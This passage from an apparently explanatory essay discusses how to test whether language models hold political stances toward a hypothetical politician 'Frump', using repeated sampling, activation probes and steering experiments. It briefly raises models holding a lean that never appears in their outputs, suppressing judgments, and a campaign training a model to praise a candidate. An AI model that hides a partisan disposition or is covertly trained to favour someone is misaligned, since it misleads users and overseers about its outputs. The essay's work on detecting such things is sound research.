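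The training examples may have mattered because they taught the model to give personal opinions without hesitation, rather than because they were about sports. The original model normally denies having such opinions. Training another version to name its favourite ice cream would help separate the two explanations. For Frump, Terry's follow-up question is a useful test by itself. If an agent rates him 2 out of 10 and then explains that he is a national treasure, the rating doesn't reflect a stable stance.

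### Reading a stance from inside the model

All these tests examine only outputs. A model that consistently answers "well-known politician" could have no lean about Frump, or it could have one that never appears in its outputs. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, might show which is true.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe found a direction in the activations of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B that tracks partisan language, and it ranked pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet correctly about 94% of the time. Tam then changed the activations along that direction while the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents". With the direction removed, the model wrote that he represents Vermont in the Senate. Pushing the activations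 left produced "a champion of the working class", and pushing them right produced "the radical left". These three completions, all from one model and one prompt, closely resemble the three about Frump.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam pushed on narrower political features instead. The base model's text became partisan, but the tuned model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output. The second claim seems too strong, since pushing along the whole direction did change the tuned model's text, and the evidence comes from one small model.

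*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares the rating a model is about to give with a probe's reading at the same moment, to test whether a judgment is absent or suppressed. The study is about people's motives, but its design could be adapted to Frump by training a probe on praise and criticism of other politicians and applying it just as a model is about to call Frump "well-known".

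Such readings need careful interpretation. Tam's tuned model scored on the Republican side on nearly every prompt, although its text was balanced. About two thirds of that offset was a constant from the tweets used in the analysis, and much of the rest came from a feature for formal text with numbered points. A probe is also sometimes unnecessary. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answered yes when asked whether a conclusion was valid. A probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but the model's own probabilities for yes and no did so nearly as well. For Frump, testers should first check whether praise is more likely than insult among the answers the model didn't print.

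Activations also depend on the prompt. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that liberal and conservative personas reorganise a model's internal representations, so testers would have to repeat the probe across wordings and instructions too. A model can also represent the views of Frump's admirers without sharing them. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) found that activations contained information about human political preferences that the outputs didn't fully show, and stresses that this doesn't mean the models hold political beliefs.

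### What passing every test would show

Suppose an agent praises Frump in nearly every sample, wording and language, and praises him more than rivals with the same record. It praises him in essays and votes for his airport, with or without a system prompt, and a well-tested probe gives the same result. This would establish a stable disposition to favour Frump, which people could use to predict what the agent will write about him. Their predictions could still be wrong because, as Röttger and colleagues note, no finite set of outputs can guarantee how a model will behave.

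Passing these tests would not settle whether the disposition is an opinion, which depends on what believing and asserting require. Frump's campaign could train a model to praise him in all these conditions, and that model would pass every test. A model trained to call him "a well-known politician" could be just as stable. Failing a test doesn't rule out an opinion either, since a person who adores Frump may keep quiet about it at work.
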